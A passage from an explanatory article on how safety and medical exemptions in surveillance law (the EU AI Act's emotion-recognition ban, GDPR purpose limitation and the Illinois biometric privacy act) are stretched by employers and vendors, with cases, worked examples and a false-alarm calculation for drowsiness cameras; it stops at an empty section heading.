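# Safety and medical exemptions in surveillance law: how they are stretched and how to keep them narrow

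## What safety and medical exemptions are

A safety exemption permits monitoring that the law would otherwise ban or restrict, to protect life or health. A medical exemption permits it for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health care. Laws that limit how employers monitor workers or schools monitor students usually contain one or the other.

Suppose a haulage company installs a dashboard camera to detect drowsy drivers. Software tracks the driver's eyes, sounds an alarm when they close for too long, and sends a clip to the office. Some months later, a manager reviewing the clips finds one of the driver eating at the wheel and puts it in the driver's disciplinary file. The company justified the camera by the danger of drivers falling asleep, and it would have had a much harder time justifying it as a way to catch drivers eating.

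A related dispute reached a labour arbitrator in Quebec in 2025. Dilara Baysal, a researcher at Bishop's University, describes it in *Bossware or safety net?*, an article in the human resources magazine HRD. The transport company Coach Canada recorded its drivers with technology from Samsara but did not tell them or their union that it was also tracking biometric data (data that software derives from a person's body or behaviour) on a large scale. The footage then circulated widely inside the company.

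### Three legal forms

Lawmakers write an exemption as an exception to a ban, as a ground for processing sensitive data, or as a definition that puts a practice outside the law's scope. This choice determines how much other law still binds the employer once the exemption applies.

An exception to a ban sets out the circumstances in which the ban does not apply. The EU's 2024 AI Act, for example, bans emotion recognition (inferring a person's emotions from biometric data such as face, voice or posture) in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who qualifies for the exception is exempt only from that ban and must still comply with other laws, including data protection law.

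Some clauses that mention safety are not exceptions, though. In 2026 California enacted AB 1883, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to track or predict workers' emotional states and from collecting their neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity (Lansing, 2026, *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*). The bill had a safety clause when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in April (*AB 1883*, 2026). The clause would have let employers keep using surveillance tools to ensure safety, provided that the tools made no AI inferences about emotion, gait, protected status or protected activity and collected no neural data. It responded to cities and counties that had complained the bill might outlaw security cameras and key fobs. It would not have allowed employers to use AI to read workers' emotions, even to prevent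 accidents.

The main example of a ground for processing sensitive data is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed nearly all handling of personal data by organisations in the Union since May 2018. An organisation needs a lawful basis to use personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty. It may collect no more than its purpose requires, must delete the data when it no longer needs them, and must let people see what it holds about them. Before it starts anything likely to put people at high risk, it must write an impact assessment analysing those risks. Article 9 adds a general prohibition on processing sensitive data. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, a summary by a German research institute, lists the categories, including health data, trade union membership and biometric data used for unique identification.

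Article 9 then sets out ten exceptions. One covers obligations under employment law. Another, listed in *Processing of sensitive data* by Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, covers "preventive or occupational medicine" and the assessment of an employee's working capacity, but only where a professional bound by secrecy is responsible for the data. Strictly speaking, Article 9 is also a ban with exceptions. The practical difference is that an employer who meets an exception may process particular data for a particular need, but must still comply with every other duty in the regulation.

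Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they make it possible to identify the person, but the AI Act's definition has no such condition. Data from a camera that measures a driver's eyelids without identifying the driver may therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. However, a record that a named driver is chronically exhausted could well be health data.

An exclusion by definition is the broadest kind of exemption, and the most litigated example is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). The Act protects retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and must get a written release. It must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once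 it has achieved the initial purpose or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data and may disclose them only with consent or in a few listed situations.

The Act also gives people a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can recover $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. A federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already pending in April 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

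The legislature excluded several things from the definition of "biometric identifier", including information that a provider captures from a patient in a health care setting and information that anyone collects, uses or stores for "health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute of 1996. Where an exclusion applies, there is no duty of notice, release or deletion, and no right to sue.

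The exclusion can also remove protection from people who are not patients. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Mosby v. The Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that it reached nurses whose employers scanned their fingers to open medication cabinets. HIPAA protects patients' information, so a nurse's fingerprint may have little protection under either statute. However, the Illinois Act has no exclusion for workplace safety, so an Illinois haulier whose drowsiness camera scans face geometry must give notice and obtain releases.

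### Why lawmakers include exemptions, and why they give way

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A 1989 European directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health in every aspect of the work. A monitoring ban without exceptions would therefore sometimes force employers to break one law to obey another. Nuclear plants, for example, have to track the radiation doses of exposed workers.

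Monitoring can prevent deaths, but the general evidence is mixed. HRD cites a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which found that digital surveillance of employees improved safety, but increased the risk of injury and affected mental health where employers used it to push productivity. If that is right, much depends on how employers use the equipment, and an exemption worded only in terms of equipment doesn't limit that use.

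The word "safety" can cover many kinds of monitoring. Fatigue, stress, poor posture and inattention can all come before an accident, so an employer can describe monitoring any of them as protection. In *Monitoring Employees' Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, Lily Ballot Jones, a research associate at the University of Melbourne, surveys products on the market, from fatigue cameras to a meditation app. They include headbands and headphones that record brain activity with the aim of optimising productivity.

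Amazon is a harder case. The California committee wrote that employers like Amazon often present their surveillance systems as a way to make workers safer, but contrasted this with an Oxfam report in which worker groups complain of high injury rates. These complaints do not settle whether the systems help, but they are a reason to ask Amazon for its figures.

Consent does little to keep an exemption narrow, because a worker who refuses may lose the job and a student may lose the course. Under the Illinois statute's definition, a "written release" in employment can be one that the employee signs as a condition of employment. Some European law is stricter. Baysal points to Italy, where certain biometric surveillance remains illegal even if the worker agrees, on the reasoning that employees are rarely free to say no.

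One sensor can have many uses. Ballot Jones describes a construction helmet, the SmartCap, that reads brain activity to detect fatigue and also collects the wearer's location. The safety purpose makes buying the helmet look acceptable, even responsible, and the employer can then easily use the data for other purposes. Her examples show that such reuse is possible, but she expects it would be difficult to prove in any given workplace, since outsiders seldom see how managers use the data.

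### Three kinds of stretching

Employers and vendors stretch exemptions by interpreting the exempt purpose more broadly, using data collected for safety for other purposes, and adding functions to an approved device.

Exemptions can be stretched by legal argument alone, without any new technology, and some of the arguments made under the Illinois health care exclusion have been bold. In *Townsend v. Estates of Hyde Park* (2026), reproduced by Law.co, a nursing home required staff to scan their hands to clock in and out. It argued that the scans were "health care operations" because it had to submit payroll records to health regulators. The appellate court rejected this in August 2026. Under the federal rules, an activity counts only so far as it relates to the functions that make an organisation a health care provider, and the notice that introduced this wording specifically excludes payroll.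 The judges also noted that the Illinois Supreme Court in *Mosby* had refused to read the clause as a "broad, categorical exclusion" of health care workers, and said they could hardly imagine what the Act would still cover if timekeeping were exempt.

Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses that it says relieve eye strain from screens, invoked both parts of the same exclusion. Its website scanned customers' faces to show how the frames would look on them. An Illinois court rejected the argument that these customers were patients in a health care setting, according to the law firm Quarles' summary, *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. The company then argued in federal court that the scans were for treatment, and the court dismissed the case. The appeals court set that dismissal aside in July 2026 in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, which FindLaw reproduces. Judge Easterbrook wrote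 that the try-on service "seems to be aesthetic, not medical", but he left the question open for evidence, so the company may still win.

Reusing data is what the manager with the sandwich clip does. The device and the recording stay the same, and the recording goes to someone with a different purpose. The legal answer is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not reuse data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. Article 5 of the GDPR requires that organisations collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and do nothing further with them that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, an organisation has to consider:

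- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, including the relationship between the parties;
- the nature of the data, and whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption.

Moving a fatigue clip into a disciplinary file does badly on most of these, because the employer has power over the driver and the driver could lose their job. But how strictly the rule limits reuse depends on how narrowly the employer first stated its purpose. A company that announces at the outset that it films drivers "for safety, training and conduct" has far more room to reuse the footage, and a regulator would then have to challenge the statement as too vague or the filming as excessive. The Illinois Act has no general rule against incompatible reuse. It addresses the problem by requiring written notice of a specific purpose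 and destruction of the data once that purpose is met.

Adding functions means changing a device, or the software behind it, so that it produces information it did not produce before. Intenseye, another product on Ballot Jones's list, analyses footage from a site's existing security cameras and flags workers who depart from safe practice. The cameras stay the same, but the system is now used to evaluate workers' conduct as well as record it. An employer who assessed the risks of the cameras years ago may not think to do so again for a software update.

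The three often occur together. A haulier might install an update that detects eating and phone use as well as closed eyes, send the new clips to the personnel department, and defend the practice by arguing that discipline makes drivers safer. That argument is about what "safety" means, and a drafter who had considered only data reuse would have no reply to it.

Much of this is usually called function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found hundreds of publications a year that used the term but none devoted to the concept, and proposed defining it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to challenge. On this account, each step looks like a little more of the same while the system becomes something different in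 kind, and calling the process "creep" is a way of demanding the debate that was never held. In 2025 a parliamentary inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria, quoted by Ballot Jones, used the term more narrowly, for employers who introduce a tool for one purpose and then covertly use its surveillance for others. Secrecy is a poor test for a statute, because an employer can announce a new use to the whole workforce and still exceed what justified the system.

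### The laws involved

Both EU regulations are changing. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025. Separate obligations cover "high-risk" systems, including many in employment and education. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notice from the Society for Computers and Law, reports a new timetable for these obligations. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

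Changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the European Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Because the wording may change, arguments about reuse that rely on the GDPR are best checked against the version in force at the time.

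The United States has no general federal statute on the monitoring of workers or students. HIPAA covers health care providers and insurers, but not the records they keep as employers. FERPA, the main student privacy statute, lets schools disclose records without consent in a health or safety emergency. States fill the gaps unevenly. Illinois has a biometric statute, and California added four workplace laws in 2026, including AB 1883 and a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. *Bossware Comes to California*, a coalition's October 2026 report on software that monitors workers, treats federal regulation as unlikely in the near future.

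## Deciding whether a use falls inside an exemption

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f), has a short exception for medical and safety reasons. The exception matters less than one might expect, because a product can avoid the ban in several ways before the exception becomes relevant.

The article bans both the sale and the use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, so it binds vendors as well as employers and schools. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a 2025 post on a labour law blog, the European Commission's original proposal had no such ban. Recital 44, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles and guide their interpretation, gives the lawmakers' reasons. They doubted that the systems had a sound scientific basis, feared that the systems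 would discriminate, and thought workers and students were in a weak position to resist them.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on all the bans in Article 5. These do not bind courts, but they are detailed and regulators are likely to start from them. Read together with the article, they give five questions to ask in order:

1. Is the product an AI system?
2. Does it identify or infer an emotion?
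3. Does it do so from biometric data?
4. Are the people concerned at work or in education?
5. If so, do medical or safety reasons justify it?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 4 is no, the ban does not apply, and the vendor never has to show that the product is necessary or limited, as the exception would require. Vendors therefore have good reason to argue about definitions first, and most of the stretching happens in those arguments.

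### Emotions, physical states and gestures

It is usually clear whether a product is AI. The Act's definition covers software that works out from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, and Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A model trained to recognise drooping eyelids is therefore AI, while a timer that tells a driver to rest after four and a half hours is not.

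The Commission reads "emotion" broadly. It treats the eleven emotions listed in Recital 18, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement, as examples rather than a complete list. A vendor also cannot avoid this definition by calling an emotion an attitude, because software that finds an angry attitude in a worker's face is inferring anger.

Recital 18 of the EU AI Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, so the term does not cover, for example, systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It also excludes detecting obvious expressions, gestures and movements, as long as nobody uses them to infer an emotion. In the Commission's examples, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but concluding that a person is happy is emotion recognition.

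These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a commentary on the bans by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that pain and fatigue also produce expressions that can pass for emotions, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, has warned that vendors could present emotion inference as merely detecting a smile.

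Stress is even harder to classify, because it shows in both body and mind and the Act does not say whether it counts as an emotion or a physical state. The Wolters Kluwer post infers that the Commission regards stress as an emotion, since the guidelines discuss stress monitoring under the exception. That seems right, because the Commission would have no reason to refuse an exception for something the ban did not cover. But the vendor of a wristband that measures heart rate could still argue that the device records a physical state, and only a court can settle the question.

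Attention monitoring is similarly hard to classify. In the Commission's view, a university may track where a student's eyes point during an online exam, but may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), also lists monitoring the attention of students or teachers as banned. Both products may use the same camera and eye-tracking data, but the exam tool reports that the student looked away for six seconds, while the emotion-recognition tool reports that the student lost interest.

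It is also disputed whether the ban covers inferring intentions. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, whereas the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", in Article 3(39), covers emotions and intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the ban therefore leaves out intentions, such as an employee's intention to resign, inferred from facial expressions on video calls. The Commission reads the ban as covering both, as did the Dutch data protection authority in its October 2024 consultation, which EPIC (2024) describes in its response. The Forum's reading fits the article's wording better, but the wider reading fits its purpose, since an employer who learns that a worker is about to resign has at least as much power over her as one who learns that she is sad.

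### Emotions inferred from text

The words "biometric data" do not appear in Article 5(1)(f). The Commission took them from the definition in Article 3(39) to give the ban a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. On this reading, the ban covers inferences from a person's face, voice, posture, gait, heartbeat, brain activity or typing rhythm, but not from what they type.

The limit has some merit, since without it the ban might cover a tone checker in an email program. But the lawmakers' reasons for the ban apply to text as well. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Different laws may apply depending on whether the software computed the score from brain signals or from the applicant's writing and old posts, though the applicant's situation is the same. Text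 may not be reliable evidence, either. Horiuchi cites a study in which language models estimated personality traits from archived Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with people's own answers at only 0.29 on average. The paper proposes that the law should apply to any technically produced claim about an identifiable person's mental state, with extra duties where the method is invasive.

Another objection, if accepted, would narrow the ban. Under Recital 14, "biometric data" in the AI Act should be read in light of the GDPR's narrower definition. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the Commission disregarded this recital when it chose the AI Act's own definition. If a court adopted the GDPR's definition, the ban would not cover systems that read a face but cannot identify the person.

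Other laws may still restrict a text-based tool. Myndoor, a small company near Milan, sells a plug-in that estimates an employee's stress from the messages they write in the chat programs Slack and Teams. Employees choose whether to switch it on. In its privacy notice, the company gave the purpose as preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance. An employer that bought the plug-in could also ask for a weekly report of overall stress levels, which the system produced only if at least ten workers were using the plug-in.

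The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, warned Myndoor in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) that giving employers these reports would probably break the GDPR and Italian law. It imposed no fine. Only one employer had received a report, and that employer could not identify the people behind the figures. But the authority could not rule out that a future customer might be able to, depending on the size and make-up of its workforce.

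The medical label did not help the company. Italian labour law bars employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job, and the authority held that this includes workers' emotional state. It also held that only the occupational physician may carry out preventive medicine at work. It cited Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act in support, without discussing whether written messages are biometric data. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026), a trade press report, presents the warning as based on the AI Act too, but the warning's operative part lists only provisions of the GDPR and the Italian data protection code.

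### Workers, students and bystanders

The Commission defines the workplace as any physical or virtual space, including cars and temporary sites, where people do tasks for an employer or organisation. They can be employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers, and the ban also protects job applicants. Education includes public and private institutions at every level, online or in person, and their admissions tests. The ban covers a language app that uses emotion recognition if a school requires its students to use it, but not if someone uses it at home for their own purposes.

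This ban does not protect customers. A call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, and a bank may use cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards. The Commission accepts that some systems will inevitably read staff as well, such as a camera that monitors a stadium crowd for aggression and also captures the security guards. It places these systems outside the ban because they are not aimed at staff, but requires operators to ensure they do not harm employees. An employer can therefore lawfully end up with readings of its own workers. It would do well to delete them at once, since the Commission gives little detail on what the safeguards should be.

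### What the exception allows

A product that reaches question 5 infers emotions from the bodies of workers or students, and the Commission would allow very little of this. For the medical exemption, it defines therapeutic uses as uses of medical devices with a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. It accepts emotion recognition that assists employees or students with autism, or improves access for people who are blind or deaf. It rejects general stress monitoring and the assessment of well-being, motivation or job satisfaction. It also rejects systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work, even though depression is a medical condition.

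"Safety" means protecting life and health, not protecting property against theft or fraud, so a shop cannot use the exception to look for guilty expressions among its cashiers. An employer may measure stress or lack of concentration where these would pose a specific danger, for example to people working with dangerous machines or chemicals.

Even then, the Commission sets further limits:

- the use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, the people covered and its scale;
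- the employer or school must have an explicit need, judged objectively against the medical or safety purpose and not by what the organisation says it needs;
- it must ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose;
- there must be safeguards, which could include a written expert opinion on the particular use, obtained beforehand;
- nobody may use the data for any other purpose, such as assessing performance.

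The article itself contains none of these limits. The Commission derives them from the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights, and a company could argue in court that the Commission has read too much into a few words. The Act's history gives some support for a narrow reading, though. The EU's data protection authorities had wanted emotion inference banned with exceptions only for "health or research purposes", according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

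The Commission also permits some training uses that the article does not mention. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its employees individually, if the personnel department does not see the results and they do not affect the employment relationship. A school may use it in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if the results cannot affect their marks. These uses are neither medical nor for safety, so an employer or school can rely only on the Commission's guidelines to justify them.

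### Intended purposes and secondary functions

The exemption depends on what the system is "intended" for. Elsewhere in the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the word has the same meaning here, the provider writes the documents on which its own exemption depends. The main check on this is the Commission's requirement that there be an objective need.

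The vendor's documentation does not establish whether the employer's use is exempt, because the article has separate bans on selling and using such systems. Suppose a vendor sells a concentration monitor for crane cabs, and a building firm uses it to decide who gets a bonus. The vendor may fall within the exception even though the firm does not. A regulator or works council should therefore ask for the vendor's documentation and also ask how the system is set up, who receives its reports and what they use them for.

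The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, contains a new definition of "safety component". Under it, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. The definition helps to decide which products are high-risk, not which uses of emotion recognition are lawful, though a vendor might cite it to justify such a use. It also covers property, which the Commission excludes from the safety exception. A sceptic could point out that, under the amended Act, systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

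The law is less clear when emotion inference is a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a program that transcribes meetings and can also infer the speakers' emotions. The Commission's examples suggest that the ban applies if an employer uses that function. For instance, the Commission says that eye-tracking software for exams falls within the prohibition if a school also uses it to detect anxiousness.

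A function that nobody has switched on is harder to classify. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that, when a company puts a product on the market, it may be enough that the technology can infer emotions. Read literally, this could cover many general-purpose assistants that process speech. But the article refers to AI systems "to infer emotions", which suggests that some purpose is required, not just the capability. A buyer can avoid the question by having the function removed, or at least disabled, with a record of who can turn it back on. The Garante similarly told Myndoor to consider deactivating functions that have no legal basis.

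### Four cases

**A drowsiness alarm in a lorry.** The alarm uses AI and reads a driver's eyelids at work, but it detects fatigue, which is a physical state. The ban does not apply, so the exception's conditions on necessity and reuse do not apply either. If a manager puts a clip from the camera into a disciplinary file, the rule against him is the GDPR's purpose limitation. Wolters Kluwer describes the exception as requiring a proportionality assessment for fatigue detection. Under Recital 18 that seems mistaken, although data protection law demands something similar. (Whether these alarms detect fatigue accurately is a separate question.)

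The answer changes if the same camera also reports that the driver is bored or irritable. Those are states of mind, so the haulier would need the safety exception. It might well qualify, since an inattentive lorry driver is as dangerous as an inattentive machine operator, but it could not then use the readings to assess the driver's work. Oddly, the AI Act therefore protects the boredom reading against reuse more strictly than the drowsiness clip.

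A call centre may use software to analyse agents' voices and show supervisors how stressed each agent is. The guidelines list tracking call-centre employees' emotions as a banned use, and general stress monitoring does not qualify for the medical or safety exemption. Stress does make people ill, but if that were enough to justify an exemption, any office could use the same software.

Hungary's data protection authority reached a similar result before the ban existed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it found in the Budapest Bank case of 2022 that the bank had breached several GDPR principles by using AI to recognise customers' and employees' emotions from voice recordings. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that interests must be balanced separately for employees because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The authority did not classify the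 voice data as biometric, so a system that falls outside the AI Act's ban because it uses no biometric data could still breach the GDPR. For example, a dashboard that analyses agents' typed chats instead of their voices would escape the ban on the Commission's reading, but it would face objections like those raised against Myndoor.

The ban on inferring emotions from biometric data in education does not stop a university from using exam software that records where a student looks, but it applies once the software labels the student anxious. The vendor might claim the exception by saying the university wants to help anxious students, but the Commission does not count assessing students' well-being as a medical reason, and cheating does not threaten life or health. The university should have the anxiety flag removed. Relabelling it "unusual behaviour" would not be enough if the software still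 works by recognising signs of anxiety. Data protection and education law determine whether the remaining surveillance is fair.

**A tool that predicts violence.** A school installs cameras with software that warns staff when a pupil appears furious and about to attack someone. The Commission gives a nearly identical example of emotion recognition. Unlike the exam tool, this one is meant to protect life and health, so the safety exception is available in principle.

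The school would still have to show an explicit need and explain why staff supervision or a way for pupils to report threats would not be enough. Software that watches all pupils in every corridor all year would probably fail the limits on time, persons and scale. A short deployment in one place after a series of assaults would have a better chance, if there was evidence that the software worked. Staff could not use the warnings to decide a pupil's marks or to build a behaviour record.

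A vendor might try to avoid needing an exemption by changing the product. Software that detects a punch is outside the ban because it reports a movement. A vendor that claims to predict violence from how a pupil walks, without mentioning anger, could argue that the article does not cover intentions, but the Commission and the Dutch authority would disagree. On the Commission's reading, software that scans pupils' messages for threats would fall outside the ban because it uses text, however many pupils it monitors.

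### Duties on a permitted system

Emotion recognition that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. Its provider must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system and design it for human oversight. An employer that uses it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, regulated products such as medical devices. A certified medical device that infers emotions could belong to both groups, and it is unclear from the new dates which deadline applies.

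A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These rules do not relax the ban itself, but an emotion recognition system sold for safety reasons in 2027 could remain in private workplaces for years without the documentation that would help an inspector judge it.

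Organisations that use emotion recognition already have other duties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required them to tell the people exposed to it. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendments did not postpone the transparency duties in general. Organisations must also support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendments softened this duty. The Commission says employers must consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it.

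National law may be stricter, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states give workers more protection. The Commission says a state could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. A 2024 directive forbids platforms to use automated monitoring to process data on the emotional or psychological state of platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app. The ban has no exception for safety and isn't limited to biometric data. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

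Fewer duties apply to the drowsiness alarm because it is not an emotion recognition system. But Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, so a haulier that buys a system intended to feed fatigue scores into appraisals would be using a high-risk system, and the same December 2027 date would apply.

### Enforcement so far

The rules for enforcing the ban applied only from 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the ban itself, so enforcement has barely begun. In May 2026, member states were still choosing the responsible authorities, according to the European Commission's first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. A data protection authority issued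 the Myndoor warning under the GDPR, before these powers were available.

For the review, the Commission consulted member states and received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others. Many of the suggestions on biometrics were to extend the ban on emotion recognition beyond work and education, for instance to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient, but marked the subject for further consideration. Most member states thought it was too early to change the list of bans because nobody had experience enforcing it.

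The 2026 amendments did not change Article 5(1)(f), so regulators and courts still have to settle the disputes over stress, intentions and text. Werner (2025), in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*, reported that the Dutch authority had already heard calls for clarity in its consultation. Until regulators or courts decide, an employer who relies on one of the narrower readings should keep a written record of its reasons and of what it will do with the data if that reading turns out to be wrong.

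## Testing whether the monitoring is needed for safety

An employer whose monitoring falls within an exemption usually still has to show that the monitoring is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same aim as well. The European Commission makes necessity a condition of the exception to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. The GDPR has a similar requirement for cameras that fall outside the ban, such as those used in drowsiness alarms.

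Because of the words "as well", an employer does not have to choose a less intrusive method that leaves more people injured. But applying the test requires knowing how well each method works. Before comparing the monitoring with less intrusive methods, it therefore helps to establish what harm it is supposed to prevent, how often that harm occurs in this workplace, whether the system detects the danger, and whether detecting it prevents the harm. Much of the useful evidence is about commercial drivers.

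### The harm and its frequency

A claim that monitoring is needed for safety can be tested only if it names a specific danger, such as drivers falling asleep on night runs. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports that roadway incidents killed 1,157 American workers in 2014, a quarter of all deaths from injuries at work. In an earlier survey of 593 long-haul lorry drivers, nearly half said they had fallen asleep at the wheel at some point.

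National figures do not show how common a danger is in one fleet, though. Most of Bell's team worked for NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety and health. They studied cameras in 315 vehicles at a delivery firm and an oil and gas services company. Harsh braking or swerving triggered a 30-second clip, and the camera vendor's staff coded what they saw. Of about 34,900 risky behaviours, 41 per cent were unfastened seat belts and 32 per cent were distractions such as eating and smoking. Fatigue, which included yawning, made up less than 5 per cent. (That may be an underestimate, since a drowsy driver who drifts gently out of lane would not trigger the camera.)

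An employer that had justified these cameras by the danger of drivers falling asleep would mostly have recorded people without seat belts. Driving unbelted is dangerous too, but the employer would have to justify the cameras separately for that risk, because the less intrusive alternatives are different. A seat belt sensor might be enough, though Bell and colleagues mention a study of ambulance crews who may have defeated the sensor by fastening the belt behind their backs.

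The vendor's list of behaviours also included rude gestures and raised voices, as unprofessional conduct. An employer relying on a safety exemption would struggle to say which accidents monitoring for these behaviours prevents.

Accident records, near-miss reports, rosters and the drivers themselves are usually better evidence of how often a hazard occurs than anything a vendor can supply. In the interviews for *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, all 44 participants said that fatigue was a problem in the transport industry. Five were transport managers who said they recognised it in drivers from signs such as mood swings, incomplete paperwork and lateness. Managers can notice these signs without a camera, but not in a driver who is three hundred kilometres away.

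### Whether the system detects the danger

*AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, 2025) describes a track test of a camera made by Nauto. The camera always sounded an alert when the driver used a handheld phone or left the seat belt off, but did so in only half the trials in which a lorry followed another vehicle too closely. In a lighter vehicle, it warned of an impending collision in at least 80 per cent of daytime trials and in half or fewer at night. Using only the outside view, it never warned of a pedestrian at night.

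The institute did not test drowsiness detection, so none of this would help an employer who wanted it. The sponsor chose the tasks, and a single driver performed them. The institute measured how often the system sounded an alert in the cab, how often the alert reached the online dashboard, and how quickly it came. It did not measure how often the system gave false alarms.

That gap is serious because when a danger is rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers are dangerously drowsy in 1 per cent of 10,000 shifts. A camera has 90 per cent sensitivity, so it raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the shifts with a drowsy driver, and 95 per cent specificity, so it stays silent in 95 per cent of the others. The second column gives the results if the company uses the camera only on shifts where 10 per cent of drivers are drowsy, such as long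 night runs.

| | All 10,000 shifts | 1,000 high-risk shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with a drowsy driver | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 495 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 67% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which equals *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)), where *p* is the proportion of shifts with a drowsy driver, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. If 1 per cent of shifts had a drowsy driver, the camera would need a specificity of about 99.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct.

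Monitoring only the high-risk shifts therefore makes the alarms more reliable and the monitoring less intrusive. The table shows the best case, in which every drowsy driver is on a high-risk shift. In reality, some drivers are drowsy at eleven in the morning, and a company that switches the cameras off by day will miss them. It has to weigh those missed cases against the 450 false alarms it avoids. Real systems also watch continuously, so there are many chances for a false alarm during one long shift.

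The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If the device only beeps, 495 false alarms are a nuisance, and may be dangerous if drivers learn to ignore the beep. If every alarm goes into a personnel file, the company has wrongly recorded 495 shifts as dangerous.

Bell and colleagues provide a rough comparison from real roads, where 55 per cent of their usable clips showed no risky driving. They had set the trigger to be more sensitive than the vendor's commercial setting, so a normal customer would probably receive fewer such clips.

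### Whether detection prevents harm

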